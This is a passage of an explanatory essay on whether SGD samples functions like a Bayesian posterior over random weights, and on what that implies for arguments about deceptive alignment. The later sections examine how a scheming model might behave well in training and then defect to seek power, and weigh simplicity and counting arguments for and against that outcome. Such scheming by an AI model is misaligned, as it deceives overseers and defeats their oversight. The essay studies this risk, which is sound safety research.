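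The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and the Gaussian process posterior. Their two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten, while the average function had a probability of $10^{-30}$. Functions found in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under the posterior. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST and other variants of SGD gave similar results. For an LSTM trained on film reviews, the two probabilities were reasonably correlated.

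The agreement is easier to achieve than the number of possible functions suggests. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so multiplying the error rates of several images closely estimates the probability of getting them all wrong. A function's probability therefore depends mostly on 100 numbers, the error rates of the individual test images. Two methods with similar error rates on each image will agree on the probabilities of a vast number of functions.

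The remaining discrepancies, which the researchers call second-order, can be large. With the optimiser Adam, increasing the batch size (the number of examples per training step) from 32 to 512 raised the test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Quadrupling the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, then lowered it to 2.14%. The prior had not changed, so the training settings alone could more than double the error.

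When Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels, the match between SGD and the Gaussian process became much weaker. SGD's error rose to 13.4%, against 5.8% for the Gaussian process, and functions that both methods found accounted for only 24.3% of SGD's probability. They suggest that SGD follows the posterior only when the bias is strong. If one function fills a vastly larger region of weight space than another, training from a random start will probably reach it more often, whatever the details of the optimiser. Those details matter more when the regions are closer in size. This argument is heuristic, and their evidence for agreement comes mainly from tasks on which the networks made few errors.

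### The debate over wide networks

Joar Skalse, a co-author, presented the work on LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in AI risk. Two objections dominated the debate there in 2020 and 2021. The first was that the calculation relies on the limit of infinitely wide layers. Peleg and Hein (2024) raise the same objection in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* and conclude that the result does not apply to practical networks.

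That conclusion goes too far, because Mingard and colleagues trained finite networks and approximated only the posterior. They cite earlier evidence that the approximation is accurate at finite width, and argue that adding parameters usually has little effect on generalisation once a network can fit the data. However, they chose wide layers to stay near the infinite-width limit, so their results provide little evidence about narrow networks. They also mention that Wenzel and colleagues found larger differences from SGD when they sampled finite Bayesian networks by Monte Carlo methods.

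The second objection was that infinitely wide networks of this kind do not learn features. Their hidden layers keep essentially the random representations they started with, whereas ordinary networks develop useful ones, such as edge detectors, during training. One reply is that the paper is about why networks with so many weights generalise at all, and that further improvements are a separate question. The Gaussian process did about as well as SGD on the paper's tasks without learning any features. But those tasks are easy, and the result may not hold for problems where performance depends mostly on learned features.

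Another reply is that the objection applies to the approximation, not to the posterior itself. If we draw finite networks at random and keep only those that fit the data, their hidden layers will on average suit the task better than those of unselected networks. To test whether SGD matches that posterior, we have to sample real networks.

### Guess-and-check

The simplest way to train a network without gradients is guess-and-check, which draws random weights until a draw fits the training set. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used it alongside other gradient-free methods in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that weights that generalise well take up most of the space of weights that fit the training data. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that the hypothesis makes similar predictions to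 the Bayesian account, because networks usually start from uniform or normally distributed weights.

Guess-and-check works only for tiny training sets. Fitting 32 two-class labels by coin flips takes about four billion attempts on average, and the estimate above implies some $10^{619}$ draws for the 10,000 MNIST images. Chiang and colleagues found that, with very few training examples, gradient-free methods reached about the same test accuracy as SGD, and concluded that good generalisation depends little on the optimiser.

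Peleg and Hein traced this result to the way Chiang and colleagues had initialised SGD. Drawing every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 makes the network's outputs very large. Once the network fits the data, the loss and its gradients are therefore close to zero, and training practically stops at the first solution it reaches. Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 2,000 small convolutional networks and 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original initialisation, SGD scored 83.6% on test images and guess-and-check 82.8%. A standard initialisation raised SGD's score to 96.3% but did not affect guess-and-check, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network does not change its decisions.

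Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already fitted the training data, but SGD improved their test accuracy in almost every case. It moved the decision boundary further from the examples, and random sampling has no mechanism for doing this. Increasing the width strengthened this effect and improved SGD's accuracy, while the accuracy of guess-and-check stayed about the same. Increasing the depth made guess-and-check worse and did not improve SGD, which they attribute to the architecture.

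The stopping rule used by Mingard and colleagues does not seem to explain the conflict with their results. They usually ended training at the first perfect fit, but the agreement remained when they trained some networks for 64 more passes through the data, using the optimiser Adagrad. A more obvious difference between the studies is the amount of data, which was 10,000 images in one and at most 32 in the other.

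### Does the gap close with more data?

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) explain the conflicting results this way in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. They contrast Peleg and Hein's work with *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*, in which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used methods from molecular simulation to estimate how much of weight space corresponds to each level of training and test performance. According to Pakman and colleagues, the Yang and Zhang study used much larger training sets. In many of its models, the typical network with low training loss did at least as well as one carefully trained by SGD, though in one example the advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough.

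To study the range in between, Pakman and colleagues used networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, with about 76,000 weights in the base model. They estimated how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy with the Wang-Landau algorithm, a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. The walk keeps a running estimate $g$ of the number of settings at each combination, and accepts a move from a combination with estimate $g$ to one with estimate $g'$ with probability $\min(1,g/g')$. It therefore favours rare combinations and ends up visiting all of them about equally often. The values of $g$ that even out the visits give the relative volumes, even for combinations too rare to find by blind guessing. The longest runs took 645 hours.

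The table shows test accuracy for the base model on ten-class problems. "Random sampling" is the most common test accuracy among all weight settings that fit the training set. The last column is the error of random sampling divided by the error of gradient descent, which here uses the whole training set at every step.

| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of errors |
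|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's advantage over random sampling generally shrinks as the data grow. On Fashion-MNIST, both the gap in accuracy and the ratio of random sampling's error to gradient descent's shrink. On MNIST, the gap shrinks but the ratio grows. A shrinking gap is weak evidence that the methods are converging, because the gap has to shrink eventually if both approach 100% accuracy. On both datasets, random sampling with 600 images still did worse than gradient descent with 300.

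The choice of optimiser complicates the comparison. With small-batch SGD, the MNIST ratio falls from 1.6 to 1.4, but mainly because SGD scored only 81.7% at 600 images, well below full gradient descent. In a deeper model on MNIST, the gap between random sampling and gradient descent widened from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 points at 600.

Data size could plausibly explain the conflict, but these experiments don't establish that it does. They use at most 600 images, while Mingard and colleagues used 10,000, and networks with binary weights may behave differently from ordinary ones. Pakman and colleagues present the work as a way to isolate geometric effects rather than as a model of large-scale training.

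### Why random networks that fit can generalise

Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) proved that random sampling can generalise in very large networks whose weights are restricted to a finite set of values. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) summarises and extends this result. Suppose a network with $w$ units per layer can compute the target, and we sample from networks with $W$ units per layer and $D$ layers, where each weight takes one of $q$ values, including zero. The large network computes the target whenever it contains the small one and ignores the remaining units. This requires fixing only the roughly $wWD$ weights that feed the small network's units, while the others can take any value.

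A random draw therefore computes the target with probability of at least about $q^{-wWD}$. Functions with error $\epsilon$ or more fit $n$ examples by chance with probability at most about $e^{-\epsilon n}$. The target outweighs them once $\epsilon n$ exceeds $wWD\ln q$, so the typical error is at most around

$$\epsilon\approx\frac{wWD\ln q}{n}.$$

An estimate based on all the weights would have $W^2D$ in place of $wWD$. For a target that needs 10 units per layer in a network with 1,000, the $wWD$ estimate is a hundred times smaller. But it still grows with $W$, so it can't explain why wider networks often do better in practice. It also assumes that a small network can compute the target, much as the simplicity argument assumes that the target is simple.

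Madhow and Wang extend the result to continuous weights, where an exact copy of the small network has probability zero. They count near-copies instead, which makes the bound weaker for targets that are sensitive to small changes in the weights. They also allow a fraction $\eta$ of the labels to be wrong, in which case their bound on the error is about $W\eta$, ignoring logarithms. With $W = 1{,}000$ units per layer, the bound is informative only if fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong.

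These theorems show that networks can generalise well without help from the optimiser, but they don't show that random sampling does as well as SGD. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), Alexander and colleagues proved that it sometimes does worse in matrix factorisation, a simplified model in which the network is a product of weight matrices, with or without a nonlinear function between them. In this model, random sampling generalises worse as the network gets wider, until gradient descent provably beats it, and better as the network gets deeper. Peleg and Hein had found that width didn't affect random sampling and depth harmed it, while Pakman and colleagues found that width mostly helped and depth had mixed effects.

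## What the bias implies for arguments about deceptive AI

If training prefers some functions to others that fit the data equally well, it may also prefer some kinds of AI to others that behave equally well in training. Researchers worry about a model that pursues a goal of its own and behaves well in training only because this will help it reach that goal later. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) calls this deceptive alignment. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) calls such a model a schemer and specifies that it seeks power for itself or for other AIs. A model can give false answers without being a schemer. For example, a language model with no ulterior goal may copy a common programming bug even though it could write the correct code.

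A schemer and an honest model can earn the same training score, so we can't tell from the score which of them training has produced. Hubinger concludes that the outcome depends on inductive biases. He cites Mingard and colleagues' finding that SGD resembles random sampling as a reason to think that the path of training matters little and simplicity matters a lot. He leans only slightly towards that view, and he also gives a separate argument for deceptive alignment that relies on the path of training.

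Estimates of the risk differ widely. Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat above human level, understands its own situation, and was trained by standard methods on varied long tasks. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

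### The simplicity argument

Hubinger's version, which Carlsmith examines in detail, runs roughly as follows:

1. Among models that do equally well in training, training favours those that are simpler to specify.
2. If the training tasks are hard and varied enough, any model that does well on them must understand the world, including what its trainers want, and must be able to plan. These parts are about equally complex in every such model.
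3. The models then differ mainly in their goals. An honest model's goal has to match the intended one, which may be complicated. A schemer can have any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to behave well for now.
4. The simplest schemer is therefore simpler than the simplest honest model.
5. So training is more likely to produce a schemer.

Hubinger concedes that a schemer is slower, since it has to work out each time that good behaviour serves its goal. But he doubts that a preference for fast computation will help much against schemers. In experiments on machine translation, the smallest networks that could fit the training data did worst on new data, so he expects developers to move away from this preference.

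In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, a section of the longer report, Carlsmith agrees that schemers probably have simpler goals but thinks the difference may be tiny. Every model in the comparison already has to represent concepts such as honesty and reward, and turning one of them into a goal may require only something like a pointer to it. If a model has $2^{50}$ concepts, it can label each with 50 bits, so an efficient labelling uses at most 50 bits on average. If each bit takes one weight and the simplest honest goal has a pointer of about average length, as Carlsmith assumes, a schemer would save at most 50 of the model's trillion weights.

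How much a 50-bit difference matters depends on how simplicity affects training. Carlsmith finds one mechanism most convincing, in which a simpler algorithm frees weights for other uses, and 50 extra weights in a trillion would hardly improve performance. Under a $2^{-K}$ prior, however, being 50 bits simpler multiplies the odds of a schemer by $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. Any extra complexity in the schemer matters just as much, and Carlsmith suggests that reasoning about when to behave well and when to defect might itself take extra weights. If it took 60 bits, the schemer would be 10 bits more complex overall, and the odds would favour the honest model by about a thousand to one. Hubinger, too, says it is unclear how many bits separate the two kinds of model.

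Carlsmith raises two further problems. First, if training selected strongly for simple goals regardless of its path, it should produce schemers with the simplest possible long-term goal, even one unrelated to training. A model trained to collect gold coins might then have the goal of maximising hydrogen, which Carlsmith finds implausible. Second, a preference for simplicity may help networks because real-world patterns are simple, but the data contain no "true goal" for a network to discover, so this gives no reason to expect simple goals.

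### The counting argument

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes a counting argument as one in which a space contains many more Xs than Ys, so we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Applied to scheming, the argument is that many different goals would lead a model to scheme and only a narrow range would make it honest, so training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith sets out this version but prefers a looser one, in which the many possible routes to scheming are a reason to take it seriously.

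Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks always overfit. They take the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992}$$

functions fit the training set perfectly. Almost all of them fail on new problems, yet the network generalised. Nor is the reason that networks can't represent the bad functions. Goldstein and colleagues, whose work the essay describes, rewarded networks for failing on held-out examples. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly and did no better than chance on the test set.

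Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when we have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it assigns depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", it gives every event a probability of 50%.

Hubinger replied that the objection counts functions, when a counting argument should count programs or weight settings, many of which compute the same function. Suppose a program has 100 bits of memory. A simple rule that fits the data takes 20 bits, and the other 80 can hold anything, so $2^{80}$ settings compute that rule. Memorising the training data takes 60 bits, and the other 40 determine the answers to new questions, which gives $2^{40}$ different overfitting functions with one setting each. The overfitting functions outnumber the rule by about a trillion to one, but the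 rule has about a trillion times as many settings as all of them combined.

This reply keeps counting as a valid method, but it also makes the counting argument depend on simplicity. If a schemer takes $s$ bits to specify, with the content of its goal left free, and an honest model takes $h$ bits, there are $2^{100-s}$ schemer settings and $2^{100-h}$ honest settings. Their ratio depends only on the difference between $s$ and $h$. One commenter on the essay therefore calls the two arguments "two sides of the same coin". Hubinger grants that researchers don't yet understand the weight space of real networks well enough to do the counting there.

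Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a goal is stored separately from the rest of the model. In their view, a network learns many habits that depend on context, and a "goal" is a human summary of the resulting behaviour. If so, training can't swap a complicated goal for a simple one while leaving the rest of the network unchanged, and there is no basis for comparing the lengths of goals. Their view doesn't rule out scheming, because a set of habits could include deception, but the existence of simple goals would no longer be a reason to expect it.

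### What the prior over functions adds

The prior $P(f)$ answers the question of how to weigh the possibilities. If SGD samples according to the prior, the odds of a schemer after training on data $S$ are

$$\frac{\sum_{f\in D,\ f\text{ fits }S}P(f)}{\sum_{f\in H,\ f\text{ fits }S}P(f)},$$

where $D$ is the set of functions that schemers compute and $H$ the set that honest models compute. This avoids the principle of indifference, because the way we draw the weights fixes every $P(f)$. But nobody has calculated either sum, and the experiments on small networks don't say how complex a schemer or an honest model is.

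The formula also assumes that $D$ and $H$ don't overlap. Two models that give the same output for every possible input compute the same function, whatever goes on inside them. The prior can therefore distinguish a schemer from an honest model only if they would act differently in some situation. The relevant inputs must include such situations, which may be extremely rare. A test set as small as the 100 images that Mingard and colleagues used would not reliably include one.

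The main evidence for the bias used the LZ complexity of truth tables, which is a poor guide to the length of a goal. If the honest function's 128 outputs form the alternating string 0101…, its LZ complexity is 21. Flipping one output in the middle, to represent a single act of defection, raises the complexity to 28. The 7 extra bits are the information needed to pick out one of 128 inputs. By this measure the defector is more complex than the honest function, whereas the simplicity argument depends on the defector being simpler.

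That example doesn't refute the argument. A short program with a simple goal could produce behaviour with high LZ complexity, just as a short program can produce the digits of π. Such behaviour would have low Kolmogorov complexity, but the experiments don't show that random networks would tend to produce it. In a discussion of the essay, Belrose said of networks' preference for simple functions, "I would be shocked if it has anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity". The LZ results show that this is too strong for small Boolean networks. However, random networks rarely compute parity even though it has a very short program, which supports a narrower version of the doubt.

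Belrose and Pope go further and argue that the known biases count against scheming. Networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes, while a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. The argument has some force because the training data never reward defection, and so do nothing to overcome the bias. But a cue that is subtle in the raw input may be obvious in a trained network's internal representation. For example, language models routinely change their answers when someone adds the word "not" to a question.

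### Pretrained models and reinforcement learning

The prior $P(f)$ assumes random weights, but developers usually start fine-tuning from a pretrained language model, whose weights already encode concepts, habits and much knowledge of the world. A small change to these weights may be enough to produce a behaviour that is very improbable in a random network, while a behaviour that would be simple to specify from scratch may need a large change. This is why Carlsmith compares how much complexity each goal adds to an existing world model, rather than the total complexity. Hubinger guesses that pretraining alone won't produce deceptive models, because predicting text is such a simple objective, but he thinks that fine-tuning on a complex goal such as human approval could.

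Reinforcement learning (RL) differs even more from the original experiments. It scores the model's responses and makes high-scoring ones more likely, whereas the Bayesian posterior discards every function that doesn't fit the labels. Belrose and Pope point out that one common form of RL, which penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, amounts to a Bayesian update. But the prior in that update is the model at the start of RL, so the comparison with random weights no longer applies.

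*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the change in a trait during RL with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In a toy model with a fixed list of prompts and responses,

$$T_{t+1}-T_t=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega_t,s).$$

Here $s$ measures how strongly a response shows the trait, $T_t$ is the trait's average level at step $t$, and $\omega_t$ is the factor by which the step multiplies a response's probability. Suppose 10% of responses show a trait and a step makes each of them 1.2 times as likely. The share showing the trait rises to 12%, and the covariance is 0.02. A trait can spread this way without causing high reward, as long as it tends to occur in responses that receive high reward.

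Simplicity doesn't appear in this equation. In the toy model, a simple trait has an advantage only if it was already common or tends to accompany high reward, and a trait that no response shows can't spread. In real networks, unlike the toy model, reinforcing one response also changes others, so a preference for simple functions could still affect which behaviours spread.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. The researchers report that tests across several RL pipelines and models supported it. These measurements are more direct evidence about fine-tuned models than $P(f)$ is, because they track a trait during the training that might produce it.

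The starting point still matters in RL. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which an early lead tends to grow. But *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which reward-seeking, where a model reasons about how to get reward instead of just doing the task, could dominate after sufficiently diverse training, however rare it was at first. This is plausibly because a strategy that works everywhere is reinforced in every environment, while a specialised habit is reinforced only in its own.

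Evidence that RL makes real language models seek reward is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that a model's tendency to side with its grader grew during RL. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find it. Reward-seeking also differs from scheming, since a model can aim for a high score without planning to gain power later.

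### Why simple functions might fill more weight space

The simplicity argument would be on firmer ground if we knew why simple functions take up so much weight space. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed to analyse Bayesian models, offers a partial explanation. Take a setting of the weights that minimises the loss, which is the measure of error that training reduces. The volume of nearby settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum shrinks roughly as

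$$V(\varepsilon)\propto\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and a smaller $\lambda$ means that more volume remains.

In an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, the loss grows with the square of the distance in every direction. Each of the $N$ weights must then stay within about $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of its best value, so the volume is proportional to $(\sqrt\varepsilon)^N$ and $\lambda=N/2$. Weights that don't affect the loss don't add to $\lambda$.

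A network with ten weights might have one solution that depends on all ten, so $\lambda=5$, and another that depends on only four, so $\lambda=2$. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ their volumes are proportional to $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-4}$. If the constants of proportionality are equal, the second solution has about a million times more volume, and at $\varepsilon=0.0001$ the ratio is $10^{12}$. So if simple functions need fewer weights to be set precisely, they will fill more of the parameter space.

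Skalse has objected that this alone does not show a bias towards simple functions. The theory implies that solutions with a small $\lambda$ take up more volume, but it doesn't determine which functions have a small $\lambda$. We could design a network that outputs a complicated built-in table unless a hundred weights have exactly the right values, in which case it computes a simple rule. The table would then fill nearly all of parameter space, and the formula for $V(\varepsilon)$ would still hold.

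One reply is that real architectures don't work like this, and that simple functions generally do leave more of their weights free. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose attribute the abundance of simple functions to the architecture and say the optimiser's role is to reduce the loss. They also cite studies in which $\lambda$ was a useful measure of a network's complexity. These replies make the link plausible for ordinary networks, but they don't refute Skalse's point, because they rely on evidence about architectures rather than on the scaling law itself.

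$\lambda$ also measures something different from $P(f)$. The experiments on $P(f)$ mostly measured the volume of parameter space that produces a given set of yes-or-no decisions, which doesn't shrink to zero, while $\lambda$ describes how fast a volume shrinks as we require lower and lower loss.

Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume itself. They move a trained network's weights in a random direction until its predictions have changed by more than a set amount. They repeat this in many directions and combine the distances into a volume, weighted by the probability distribution used for the initial weights. Purely random directions almost always miss the few flat ones that contribute most of the volume, which can make the estimate too small by millions of orders of magnitude. The researchers therefore sample flatter directions more often and correct for the oversampling. Any remaining error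 is likely to make the estimate too low.

Scherlis and Belrose found that networks that overfit have smaller volumes than those that generalise well, as the volume hypothesis predicts. The volume also shrank as language models trained, which is consistent with the models learning more complex functions. Even so, they think real training probably doesn't sample exactly from the Bayesian posterior. They consider it more reasonable that, among separate low-loss regions, the probability of training ending in each one is proportional to its volume.

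For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate that random initial weights would closely match the trained network's predictions with a probability of about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$, or 1.2 billion bits. That is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits commonly used to store one, so the estimate is only a loose guide to the length of the network's shortest description. Carlsmith's 50-bit difference between a schemer and an honest model would change the probability by 15 orders of magnitude out of 360 million. To detect that difference, the method would need to get the exponent right to about one part in 24 million, unless the errors in the two estimates largely cancelled.
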